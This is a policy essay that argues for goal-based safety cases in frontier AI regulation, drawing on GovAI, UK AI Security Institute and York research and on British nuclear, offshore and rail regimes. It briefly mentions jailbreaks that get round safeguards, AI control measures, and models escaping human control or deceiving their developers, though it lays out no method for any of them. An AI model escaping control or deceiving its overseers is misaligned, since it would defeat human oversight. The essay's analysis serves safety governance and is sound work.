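# The case for goal-based safety cases in frontier AI regulation

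## What a safety case is and what its proponents want regulators to do

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated operational context, with evidence for each claim. The method comes from British engineering. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates its first use to the nuclear industry in 1965 and traces its spread to offshore oil and gas, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing. Since 2024 a loose group of researchers, engineers and government scientists has proposed it for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable systems available. They want developers, the companies that train these systems, to argue in writing before releasing a system that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or an escape from human control.

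Many proponents of safety cases also want the law to require them. Under goal-based regulation, a regulator sets the safety outcome, and the company chooses how to meet it and justifies that choice in a safety case. The usual alternative is a prescriptive rule, which legally requires a company to use a specific measure, test or design.

### The four parts

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, divide a safety case into scope, objective, argument and evidence. They fill in each part for an imaginary system.

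The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds. The imaginary model in the sketch has one trillion parameters. Its developer trained it on web text with 10^26 arithmetic operations, fine-tuned it on human feedback, and offers it over the internet to anyone with a free account. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), and for further training that uses more than a tenth of the original computing power. Once the system exceeds that margin, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

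The objective is the top claim, and it sets what counts as safe enough. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. There is no agreed figure. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable ceiling on the probability of catastrophe over a deployment period, and "thousands of deaths" as an example of a catastrophe. If the period lasts a year, that ceiling is ten thousand times looser than the sketch's. An objective can also be comparative, as when the maker of a self-driving car undertakes to match a human driver, or include the British duty known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a company reduces risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. In a regulated industry the regulator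 usually picks the objective, so under a goal-based law a government still faces the hard choice of how much risk to allow.

A safety case needs an argument to connect the objective to the evidence, because testing alone cannot show that a risk is as low as 1 in 10 million. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001), a paper by staff of Britain's aviation regulator and the safety consultancy Adelard, puts the most that tests can convincingly show for software at about 100,000 hours between failures, or a little over eleven years. One event in ten million years is one in roughly 88 billion hours, which is nearly a million times longer. The comparison is crude, since a software failure is not a mass-casualty event, but with a difference that large the developer has to rely on reasoning for what tests cannot show.

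Buhl and colleagues cross it with an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question, even if somebody tries to make it do so. The developer breaks this claim into a number of red lines, each a dangerous ability, and shows that the system stays short of all of them. Clymer and colleagues spell out the steps that such an argument needs:

- A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) lists the ways in which users, or the system itself, could bring about a catastrophe if nothing restrained them.
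- The team designs stand-in tasks, chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out anything on the list.
- The system fails the tasks even after the developer has trained it specifically to pass.
- That training is good enough to bring out the ability if the system has it.
- The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as the case is to hold.
- The red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the system and its real users will be.

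Clymer and colleagues single out the last step as hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. The possibility that a user builds better scaffolding than the team tried would be a defeater, the engineers' term for a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A reviewer's job is largely to look for defeaters, by asking first whether the smaller claims, if true, together show that the objective is met, and then whether the evidence supports each one.

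Clymer and colleagues describe three other kinds of argument for systems that do have dangerous abilities. A developer can argue that protective measures would stop the harm (a form of safeguards argument that they call control), that the system reliably behaves well even though it could do harm, or, for very advanced systems, that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that growing abilities would push developers from inability arguments to these, but they found no well-established methods for making them.

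The evidence in the sketch consists of a report on how the developer identified the risks, a record of the experts who helped draw the red lines, the results and code of ability tests, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how far improvements after release could raise the system's abilities. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch to illustrate the form of a safety case, and caution that a case built like this might not be adequate even for near-term systems.

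### How it differs from other safety documents

Buhl and colleagues treat a safety case as distinctive because its author claims an outcome, that the risk is acceptable, and explains why the evidence is enough to show it. A developer could publish a great deal about a model without making that claim. A test report might record that the model failed most steps of a laboratory exercise, and leave readers to work out whether the failure matters. A completed checklist records that the company took certain steps. A model card, the summary of a model and its test results that developers publish at release, comes closer to a safety case. Buhl and colleagues think that the cards from 2023 and 2024 arguably contained unstated inability arguments, and that a first safety case could write the argument out.

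A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer can use a safety case to show that it has followed its own framework, but Buhl and colleagues argue that the case must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

The closest alternative to a safety case is the risk report, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues for in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A risk report gathers the evidence on the present and near-future level of catastrophic risk at a company and discusses the biggest problems with how the company handles it. Its author need not conclude that anything is safe. Greenblatt expects that pressure to produce safety cases would mostly yield bad ones and would make staff less likely to look for evidence of danger. This is a serious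 worry, because people who set out to prove a conclusion tend to find support for it. Greenblatt still thinks a developer should plausibly try to write a safety case, include it in the risk report for others to criticise, and say so openly when it can no longer make a compelling one.

### Goals, rules and management duties

Penny and colleagues explain goal-based regulation with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive regulator tells the landowner to put up a one-metre rail along the edge. A goal-based regulator tells the landowner to prevent people from falling over, and lets the landowner choose whether to use a rail, a thick hedge or a path moved well inland. If a child climbs through the rail and falls, the landowner has still obeyed the prescriptive rule, and the blame goes to whoever wrote it, whereas under the goal-based rule the landowner has failed to do what the law required.

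Now suppose the regulator orders the landowner to survey the cliff every spring, list the hazards and keep a written plan for dealing with them. This order sets no level of safety, so a landowner with a diligent plan and a dangerous cliff could comply with it for years. People often mistake it for goal-based regulation because the landowner still chooses the measures. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, found that such rules are often called "performance-based" even though they prescribe a means, namely a management system. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a paper for the British business ministry, makes the same distinction, explaining that an inspector enforcing a management duty checks that adequate plans exist and that the company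 follows them, but does not assess what the plans achieve.

A duty to write a safety case could be either process-based or goal-based. It is goal-based only if the document has a real objective at the top and a reviewer has the authority to find that the developer has not met it. Otherwise, the developer only has to produce a document. No inspector can observe in advance that a catastrophe will not happen. Decker notes that where a goal concerns future risks, enforcement may have to rest on expert judgement, and the practical use of a safety case is to give the experts an explicit chain of reasoning to judge.

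Few people want purely goal-based regulation. Decker finds that regulators almost always mix goals with rules, and Buhl and colleagues favour a mix too. They suggest that a regulator could keep specific rules for well-understood risks, require certain safeguards outright, and turn the lessons of past safety cases into rules for systems no longer at the frontier. The evidence does not settle whether goals or rules work better. Decker and the Transportation Research Board both report a shortage of systematic studies. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, compared the "worldviews" behind the two preferences and reached no definitive conclusion on whether there is an empirical basis for favouring one. Habli and colleagues, who have spent their careers on safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown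 that they work. The argument for using them on frontier AI therefore rests mostly on what the industry and the technology are like.

### Writing, review and decision

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-step process. The developer writes the case, a reviewer tests it, and a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, decides whether to go ahead. The reviewer can be an internal team, an outside body or the regulator, which sometimes also makes the decision. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues add that either the reviewer or the decision-maker can reject the case and send it back with comments. The decision can also be about something other than a launch. In one of their examples, somebody posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) on social media,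 and the company's incident team uses the existing case to judge whether the safeguards still suffice.

The amount of independent scrutiny in a "review" can vary a good deal. In the British air traffic regime that Penny and colleagues describe, the large national operator approved its own safety cases under procedures that the regulator approved and audited, while smaller organisations typically submitted theirs to the regulator.

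The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Penny and colleagues write that building a safe system is not enough, because the regulator needs explicit evidence that it is safe. If a developer has never tested whether its model can help with a cyber-attack, that gap counts against the developer, whereas it would work in the developer's favour if the regulator had to prove danger.

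The presumption matters most for systems that nobody yet knows how to show are safe. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the day were not yet possible, and in 2025 its researchers said they still could not write "full and correct" ones. Buhl and colleagues argue that if a developer cannot make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system, it should not deploy the system. In their view, the missing science is needed before deployment, but not before regulators ask for safety cases. A critic might instead conclude that the method is useless where the danger is greatest. Buhl and colleagues grant that a system might in theory be safe even if no one can write down why, but they find it hard to imagine a real instance.

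That reply is logically sound, but it assumes that somebody will refuse permission. Greenblatt doubts that "the developer could not demonstrate safety" will move anyone to strong action, and the doubt seems well founded inside a company racing its competitors. The presumption needs a reviewer or regulator with the power to refuse permission. Clymer and colleagues also propose that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, so that a decision-maker hears both sides as a court would.

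### The proponents and their disagreements

Four groups have done much of the work behind this proposal. GovAI wrote the fullest argument for using safety cases in regulation. Clymer and colleagues, from three universities and the Center for AI Policy, supplied the classification of arguments that most later work uses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, made safety cases a research programme, with partners that included GovAI and two frontier developers. The fourth group is safety engineers, many at the University of York, who worked on safety cases long before anyone applied them to frontier AI. Because the groups overlap (Marie Buhl was lead author of the GovAI paper and then wrote for the Institute), their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might look.

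Proponents differ in what they ask of government. Buhl and colleagues at GovAI conclude that industry conditions favour using safety cases to test legal compliance, but accept that regulators may want to wait until regulators can tell developers clearly what they expect. The Institute's researchers think safety cases are currently most likely to be used inside companies. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, presents the method as a way to help developers keep the voluntary safety commitments they made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

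The sharpest criticism comes from Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) at York, who argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In safety engineering, developers build the case alongside the system, from the first design decisions until the system is retired. Much of the AI work concentrates on deployment, when the developer argues that tests have found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and that the tests before release are one step among many. If safety cases appeal to regulators because of their record in other industries, that record doesn't support a version that leaves out the methods behind it. The criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions, than to the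 GovAI paper, which asks developers to start the case when they plan a training run and to keep updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues still find the GovAI paper's treatment of this brief.

Habli and colleagues also object that work on frontier AI mostly focuses on whether a model has some dangerous ability, apart from any particular use. They want the case to cover the whole system in its setting, including its users and the software and safeguards around it, and to address everyday harms (such as a wrong recommendation in intensive care) as well as catastrophes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), however, argues that the classical methods rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which general-purpose models lack. Both points can be true, because developers can record design decisions from the start without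 knowing every way a model can fail, even though they largely need that knowledge to list its hazards in advance.

Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety cases into hard standards where appropriate. Feakins and colleagues reply that this gives up the flexibility that justified the method. They also object to risk cases, which they say the British Ministry of Defence examined and rejected. On standards, their position may be closer to GovAI's than it sounds, because GovAI would apply rules to systems at a level of ability that regulators have already seen and still require a separate argument for the newest systems.

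Proponents give several reasons for preferring this approach to a list of required measures. Safety cases have a long history in nuclear, offshore and rail regulation. A written argument gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. Fixed technical requirements would go out of date. Developers know their systems best, so they should be the ones to show that those systems are safe. A case can justify a framework's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards, and a regulator can ask for more proof where the risk is greater. Developers and reviewers would learn from early, imperfect attempts. If something goes wrong, investigators and courts would have a record from the time of what the developer believed and why.

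## Nuclear, offshore and rail safety regimes as models

Proponents appeal mostly to British precedents. In the nuclear, offshore and rail industries, a company had to write a safety case and get someone else to accept it before it could operate. The regimes differed in who accepted the safety case and what happened afterwards, and the rail regime no longer exists in the form proponents describe.

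### Nuclear licensing and the Robens report

Britain began licensing nuclear sites after the Windscale fire of 1957, when a reactor in north-west England burned for about three days and released radioactive material over the surrounding country. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959 and consolidated it in 1965. Safety engineers date the first formal safety cases to 1965. The company that wants to run a site writes the safety case. According to Buhl and colleagues, the regulator must approve it before granting a licence to build or operate. The company must then keep the case current as the plant changes and periodically re-examine all of it, in practice about every ten years.

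The nuclear regime is the oldest of the three, but it offers little evidence that safety cases work. Britain's first full-scale nuclear power station opened in 1956, so there was hardly any period of unlicensed operation to compare with what came later. Serious reactor accidents are also so rare that a good regime and a mediocre one could have the same record for decades.

Most British workplaces had a very different kind of law, made up of detailed rules that had accumulated industry by industry. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review it. In its 1972 report, the committee argued that there was too much of this law and that it encouraged people to think of safety as the inspectors' business. Robens wanted the people who create risks, and those who work with them, to take the main responsibility for controlling them.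 He called this self-regulation, a term that in AI policy usually means voluntary promises, but he wanted general legal duties enforced by inspectors. Parliament largely agreed. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" and created the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to enforce the law.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

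The offshore oil industry kept its detailed rules for almost twenty years longer. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, traces how this happened. In 1965 Britain's first offshore drilling rig, the *Sea Gem*, collapsed and killed 13 workers, and in 1971 Parliament passed a law that put a manager in charge of safety on each installation. After a blowout in Norwegian waters in 1977, the government asked the Burgoyne Committee to review the regime. The committee advised in 1980 that the Department of Energy, rather than HSE, should keep regulating offshore safety, and the department kept its prescriptive approach. Acheampong and colleagues describe the result as a compliance mentality, in which a company that followed the rules had little incentive to study the particular dangers of its own platform.

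On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump that had been shut down for maintenance. Condensate, a highly flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, leaked out and exploded. Fires destroyed the platform, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 with 106 recommendations, including that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) should take over offshore safety and that operators should write a safety case for every installation. According to Mansfield (1992), the inquiry expected that goal-setting regulations would eventually supplement the older prescriptive ones.

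The regulations followed in 1992, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how they worked in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The operator of a fixed platform, or the owner of a mobile rig, wrote the safety case. The case had to show that the company had adequate systems for managing safety, and that it had reduced the risk to people from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable or had firm plans to do so. HSE assessed the case and decided whether to accept it. After 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation on the British continental shelf without an accepted case.

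Companies originally had to resubmit their cases every three years, though later amendments relaxed this. According to Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, the operator of a production platform must also notify the authorities of a new platform early in the design, and generally has to submit a revised case if it moves a platform that already has an accepted one. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, HSE and the Secretary of State now decide jointly whether to accept a case.

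HSE raised its concerns about a case in written notes ranked by seriousness. By the end of March 1995 it had sent 13 notes about problems that a company had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Some of these led to physical changes, such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. HSE accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the November deadline and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, although it accepted many of them only after the company committed to major improvements.

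The threat of refusal seems to have influenced companies during the negotiations even though the regulator never refused anyone, since they agreed to spending they had not planned. The Health and Safety Executive suspects that the indirect effect was at least as large, because companies that knew an inspector would probe their safety case examined their own platforms more thoroughly beforehand. Both effects depend on companies believing that the regulator would shut a platform down. AI developers would likewise need to believe that a regulator would stop the release of a model.

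Offshore regulation also combined goals with specific requirements. In 1989, before the inquiry had reported, the government ordered companies to fit emergency shutdown valves, and in 1995 it added regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response to support the safety cases. When researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers for the evaluation, the most common fear about the new regime was that it would drift back to prescription, mainly because of these supporting regulations.

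### Why the railways gave up safety cases

Rail safety cases arrived with privatisation. Under 1994 regulations, each train operator submitted its case to Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, and Railtrack submitted its own case to HSE. Railtrack therefore decided whether its own customers were safe enough to run trains. In October 1999, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. New regulations in 2000 transferred responsibility for accepting operators' cases from Railtrack to HSE. The Health and Safety Commission, HSE's parent body, had recommended the change, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament.

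That regime lasted less than six years. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains how it worked and why the government replaced it. HSE accepted each case once. The case came up for review after three years, and the operator needed HSE's agreement before making any material change to its arrangements in the meantime. But HSE had no power under the old regulations to revoke its acceptance if the operator's standards slipped.

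The main reason for the change was European law. A 2004 directive set up a common system across the European Union so that differences in national safety rules would not stop railway companies from working across borders. Each company had to maintain a safety management system, meaning its organised arrangements for finding and controlling risks, and hold a certificate showing that a safety authority had accepted that system. *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* therefore forbid anyone to run a train on the main line without both.

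The Department also had its own reason, which is more directly relevant to AI. It wanted a quicker, less bureaucratic procedure, and it wanted inspectors to spend less time assessing safety cases on paper and more time checking on the railway whether companies were controlling their risks. The new certificate lasts at most five years, and the regulator must revoke it if the company no longer meets the conditions. Companies must notify the regulator of major changes but no longer need its formal agreement.

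The change in rail regulation seems to count only mildly against safety cases. The Department for Transport described the old and new regimes as "broadly comparable in intention and effect". Ten years later, its *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) said that a detailed safety case regime had been replaced by a similar requirement for a safety management system. The 2000 regulations had already required operators to describe such a system in their safety cases and to follow it. The railways seem to have given up a longer document and a slower procedure more than a different idea of safety. But this also suggests that a rail safety case was never quite the argument about outcomes that proponents want from AI developers, and that it had a good deal in common with a duty to manage safety.

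Proponents seldom mention this history. Buhl and colleagues cite the 2000 regulations when they list rail among the industries in which a regulator must approve a safety case, although the government had replaced those regulations eighteen years earlier. For anyone drafting an AI law, the 1994 arrangement shows the danger of letting a business partner accept the safety case, and the 2000 arrangement shows that a regulator needs the power to withdraw its acceptance as well as to give it.

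### Evidence that the regimes reduced risk

Buhl and colleagues admit that there is "little empirical evidence" that safety cases are effective, and add that the nature of risk makes such evidence difficult to produce. They rely instead on practitioners' opinions, citing Rinehart and colleagues (2017) for the finding that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, and a 2012 report by the Health Foundation, a British charity, for the claim that safety cases are recognised best practice in the UK. These opinions deserve some weight, because engineers can see whether writing a case led them to fix something, but people who have built careers on a method rarely consider it useless.

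The best figures come from the offshore industry. The Health and Safety Executive's 1995 evaluation used 13 safety cases that had enough numbers to compare the risk on an installation before and after the company's planned improvements. Across all 13, expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

These deaths are modelled from risk figures in the companies' own safety cases, which the companies wrote to win acceptance, and the "after" figure assumes that they would carry out the planned work and that it would succeed. HSE thought it unlikely that the regulations alone explained the reduction. Companies had begun to change their platforms straight after Piper Alpha, other laws were coming into force, and some improvements made commercial sense anyway. The estimates could also understate the regulations' effect, because some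 companies acted early when they expected safety cases to become compulsory, and a comparison that starts with the regulations would miss those changes.

The 90% figure in the same evaluation is a forecast, not a measured fall in deaths. Before the regulations took effect, HSE's economists estimated that a 90% reduction in risk was achievable over time. The evaluation describes the modelled 70% as "not inconsistent" with that estimate.

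Acheampong and colleagues looked for an effect in actual events by counting hydrocarbon releases, the leaks of oil and gas that can lead to a fire like the one on Piper Alpha, on British installations from 1995 to 2011. They estimated the yearly trend with a regression that controlled for the number of installations and their type, age, location and water depth. Releases fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They read this as a sign that companies and the regulator were committed to reducing major hazards in line with the principles of the safety case regime.

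The study cannot show that safety cases caused the fall. Its data begin when the regime was already in force, so there is no earlier trend to compare, and it has no comparison country that kept its old rules. When the oil price is added to the regression, the estimated fall shrinks to 0.8% a year and is no longer statistically significant. When the regression estimates each year separately, the estimates for 1996 to 2004 are all within about 8% of the 1995 level. Almost all of the drop comes after 2005, a decade after companies had their first cases accepted. The 2011 estimate is nearly five times the 1995 level, but it is very imprecise. Safety cases might work slowly, as new platforms replace old ones, but the drop might equally be due to some other change in the mid-2000s.

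The 2006 memorandum reports a general improvement in railway safety that continued after privatisation in 1994. Rail safety cases began the same year, so national accident figures cannot separate their effect from that of privatisation. The Department for Transport had just as little evidence for the change it was making. It put the cost of all main line accidents at £1.32 billion over ten years and expected some saving once inspectors moved from paperwork to the track, but could not estimate how much.

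There are more surveys, and their results are favourable. For the offshore evaluation, the Aberdeen researchers collected 1,102 questionnaires from workers, mostly at heliports, and 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. However, more than a fifth of the workers wrongly believed that HSE wrote the cases. The researchers also interviewed managers at 21 companies, nine of which said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report, but the distinction is somewhat artificial because the report had recommended the regulations.

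Surveys in which an industry approves of its safety cases do not give a reason to prefer them to the alternative, because people in the rail industry also approved of the regulations that replaced safety cases. In a 2015 survey by the rail regulator, 71% of the 56 respondents agreed that these regulations were working well. Either both regimes are good, or people tend to approve of a regime once they are used to it.

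The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the offshore industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying with the safety case regulations by the end of 1995, and the savings that companies could quantify by then were small. An accepted safety case also does not guarantee a safe system, as the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed. The evidence suggests that safety cases probably helped offshore, mainly by exposing a few very dangerous old platforms, but nobody has measured by how much.

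### The argument from analogy

How much should this history count for frontier AI? Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning that they find in the two founding papers, by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues. It runs roughly as follows:

- Fact: engineers have used safety cases in safety-critical settings.
- Premise: those settings provide useful scenarios and techniques that people can carry over to frontier AI.
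- Conclusion: developers should use safety cases to assure frontier AI systems.
- Condition: if nobody carries over any of the relevant techniques, the premise becomes irrelevant and no longer supports the conclusion.

The first line of the reconstruction is only that engineers have used safety cases, which is certainly true, but the conclusion also depends on those safety cases having done some good. Feakins and colleagues say, in introducing the argument, that both papers rely on *successful* use. The evidence for success is thin, as Buhl and colleagues admit. The analogy therefore starts from a plausible but unestablished belief about other industries.

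The proposal does not depend entirely on the analogy with older industries. Buhl and colleagues also identify conditions that make safety cases preferable to specific rules in regulation, such as a small number of companies that know much more than the regulator, and argue that frontier AI probably meets most of them. Someone could accept that reasoning without believing that safety cases had ever prevented an accident. The analogy does matter to a legislator who wants to know whether safety cases have worked in practice, but its relevance depends on how closely frontier AI resembles the older industries.

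The most serious difference is how well people understand the hazard. An engineer who estimates the risk of fire on an offshore platform knows how gas spreads and burns, and can look up how often equipment leaks. British installations had 4,294 hydrocarbon releases between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major, and each gives a little evidence about how a large accident might start. Developers of general-purpose AI systems have no comparable record of near misses for the catastrophes their systems might cause, and no theory that predicts what a trained model will do. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods of safety engineering may work poorly in these conditions.

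Still, the older numbers were open to doubt. HSE's assessors questioned whether the companies' risk models and data were adequate, and some managers doubted the models' estimates of expected deaths. Offshore safety cases were useful despite these doubts. AI developers, however, lack the confidence that comes from long experience of the same kind of failure.

A second difference is that a platform or a power station has a known location and a known number of people on it, whereas a developer may offer a model to anyone with an internet connection. Rail is closer to this than the other two industries, because many companies run trains over a network that somebody else controls. Under the 2000 regulations, train operators had to comply with the safety case of Network Rail, Railtrack's successor. But some users of an AI system will try hard to get round its safeguards, which rail passengers rarely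 do. An AI regulator may also be less able to correct a mistake. HSE could stop a platform from operating, but if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy, and withdrawing acceptance would do very little to stop people using it.

Speed is another problem in applying these regimes to AI. Offshore operators resubmitted their cases every three years, and nuclear sites review theirs about every ten. The rail regulator has four months to decide on a certificate application, by which time an AI developer may have a newer model ready. Timing was a problem even for offshore platforms, which are built slowly. After looking at the first 13 cases that companies had submitted for platforms still in design, HSE wanted a better balance between how detailed a case was and how early in the project it arrived.

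The older regimes required revision both on a fixed timetable and whenever something important changed, such as when an operator moved a platform or a train company altered its arrangements. A fixed timetable would not suit frontier AI, but the requirement to revise after important changes carries over well. The expiry margin in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is an example of this second approach.

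These differences do not favour prescriptive rules either. If nobody understands a hazard well enough to write a convincing safety case, a regulator is unlikely to understand it well enough to write a good rule. The analogy supports borrowing the procedure, in which a company must make its case to someone independent who can refuse it, cannot legally operate until it is accepted, and has a duty to revise it. The analogy gives much less reason to expect an accepted AI safety case to deserve the trust that people place in an accepted case for a power station.

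### Building the case from the start

Feakins and colleagues raise a different objection to the analogy. They think the methods of safety engineering would suit AI, but that AI researchers have mostly left out the central one, which is building the safety case throughout a system's life and not just for its release.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute for a separate "pretraining safety case", covering the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text. They think that dividing the case hides how a decision at one stage creates a problem at another. They object to what they read as a suggestion in the same work that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation becomes more necessary as systems become more capable. The history of the older industries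 supports this view, since most managers in the offshore evaluation thought that the important changes after Piper Alpha had been in attitudes and procedures more than in equipment.

They illustrate the alternative with the risk that a model helps somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer first asks where the ability comes from and finds relevant science in the pretraining text, which is too large to filter completely. It then trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, it also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the developer records each step. In a full safety case, the evidence about both weapons and models that deceive their developers would cover development, deployment and the period after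 release.

The pattern Feakins and colleagues propose is helpful, but it is as much of a sketch as the work it criticises. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, with no figure for how likely such an impact may be. They acknowledge that other industries have established standards from which an engineer can derive specific safety requirements, and that frontier AI does not. A developer following their advice would know when to write things down, but often not what standard to meet.

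The AI researchers had already given a partial answer. Buhl and colleagues advise starting the case before a training run, and Clymer and colleagues say that a developer could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Neither paper develops this in detail, so the charge of neglect is fair, but it is harder to argue that they have abandoned the method. As Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the argument, the analogy fails only if *no* relevant technique carries over, and they acknowledge that the AI papers draw on safety engineering's literature and notation.

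The offshore record suggests a better reply, which neither side makes: a safety case written after the system exists can still do a lot of good, provided that the regulator can insist on changes. When the regulations came into force, companies had already designed and built many North Sea platforms without safety cases, and all 225 cases that HSE had accepted by November 1995 were for existing installations. These cases came as late in the life of the design as the AI cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise, yet most of the modelled reduction in risk came from three of the oldest platforms in the sample.

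How much this helps an AI developer depends on what the developer can still change. After training a model, it can add monitoring, restrict who has access, or train the model further to refuse certain requests. It cannot easily remove what the model learned from a particular set of virology papers, and would probably have to repeat the most expensive part of training to be sure that knowledge was gone. The developer therefore needs to have made the safety argument for choices this hard to reverse, such as including those papers, before training begins.

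## Why writing out the argument lets others contest it

When a developer releases a model, somebody at the company has concluded that it is safe enough to release. The reasoning may be as short as "it failed our hacking tests", but it already depends on several premises: that the tests resemble real attacks, that the testers got the best out of the model, and that attackers could not use it in some way that nobody tried. Proponents of safety cases want the developer to write these premises down so that other people can dispute them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

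- Every decision to release a system already rests on an argument that the system is safe enough.
- While the argument is unwritten, a critic can doubt the conclusion but cannot point to the step that fails.
- A safety case states each assumption as a separate claim.
- A reviewer can reject one of those claims, and the developer then has to repair it, reach the conclusion by another route, or give the conclusion up.

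Companies clearly already rely on such arguments. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that the usual safety techniques, such as listing dangerous scenarios and testing for dangerous abilities, contain an implicit argument that the whole system is safe. It is much less certain that a developer will have to respond when somebody rejects a claim, because writing out the argument doesn't ensure that anyone will review it or require the developer to answer a reviewer.

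Buhl and colleagues list four benefits of making the argument explicit. It can expose gaps in the reasoning, which matters for frontier AI because risk assessment is new there and likely to contain mistakes. It also shows which claims depend on which evidence, so if a safeguard stops working, the developer can look up every claim that relied on it. It helps people find out exactly where they disagree. For example, two experts may accept the same test results and differ only over whether a test puzzle resembles a power station's network. Finally, a board member who cannot interpret a test score can read why it matters and under what conditions the system stays safe.

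### An argument about cyber-attacks

The template by Goemans and colleagues, who worked at GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out an inability argument that an AI system does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyber-attacks, in enough detail for a reader to contest it. The template is now a historical example, because inability arguments about hacking have become hard to make for the most capable models.

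The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A broad claim sits at the top, and each argument step either breaks a claim into parts or replaces it with one that is easier to check. Most steps need an assumption, which the notation shows beside the step as a "side-claim". For example, if a developer breaks cyber risk into five scenarios, the side-claim is that the five cover every scenario that matters.

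The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to compare it with one. They split the claim into one about conventional attacks, which a developer can list and test for, and one about novel attacks, which it cannot.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk scenarios that combine a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The developer tests the easiest harmful scenarios first, reasoning that a system too weak for those is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

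Developers can't test a model by having amateurs use it to attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. In these, the player proves a skill by finding a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set of exercises covers discovering weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To choose the pass mark, the developer needs to know, ideally from an experiment, how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search to help them.

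The argument ultimately rests on a statement about results, such as "the system did not score above the apprentice level on the discovery tasks." A low score is informative only if the evaluators drew out the system's full ability. Under the template, they should therefore give the model tools and scaffolding, train it on examples of success, and keep improving the set-up until further effort no longer helps. Independent reviewers then read the report and the transcripts of individual runs.

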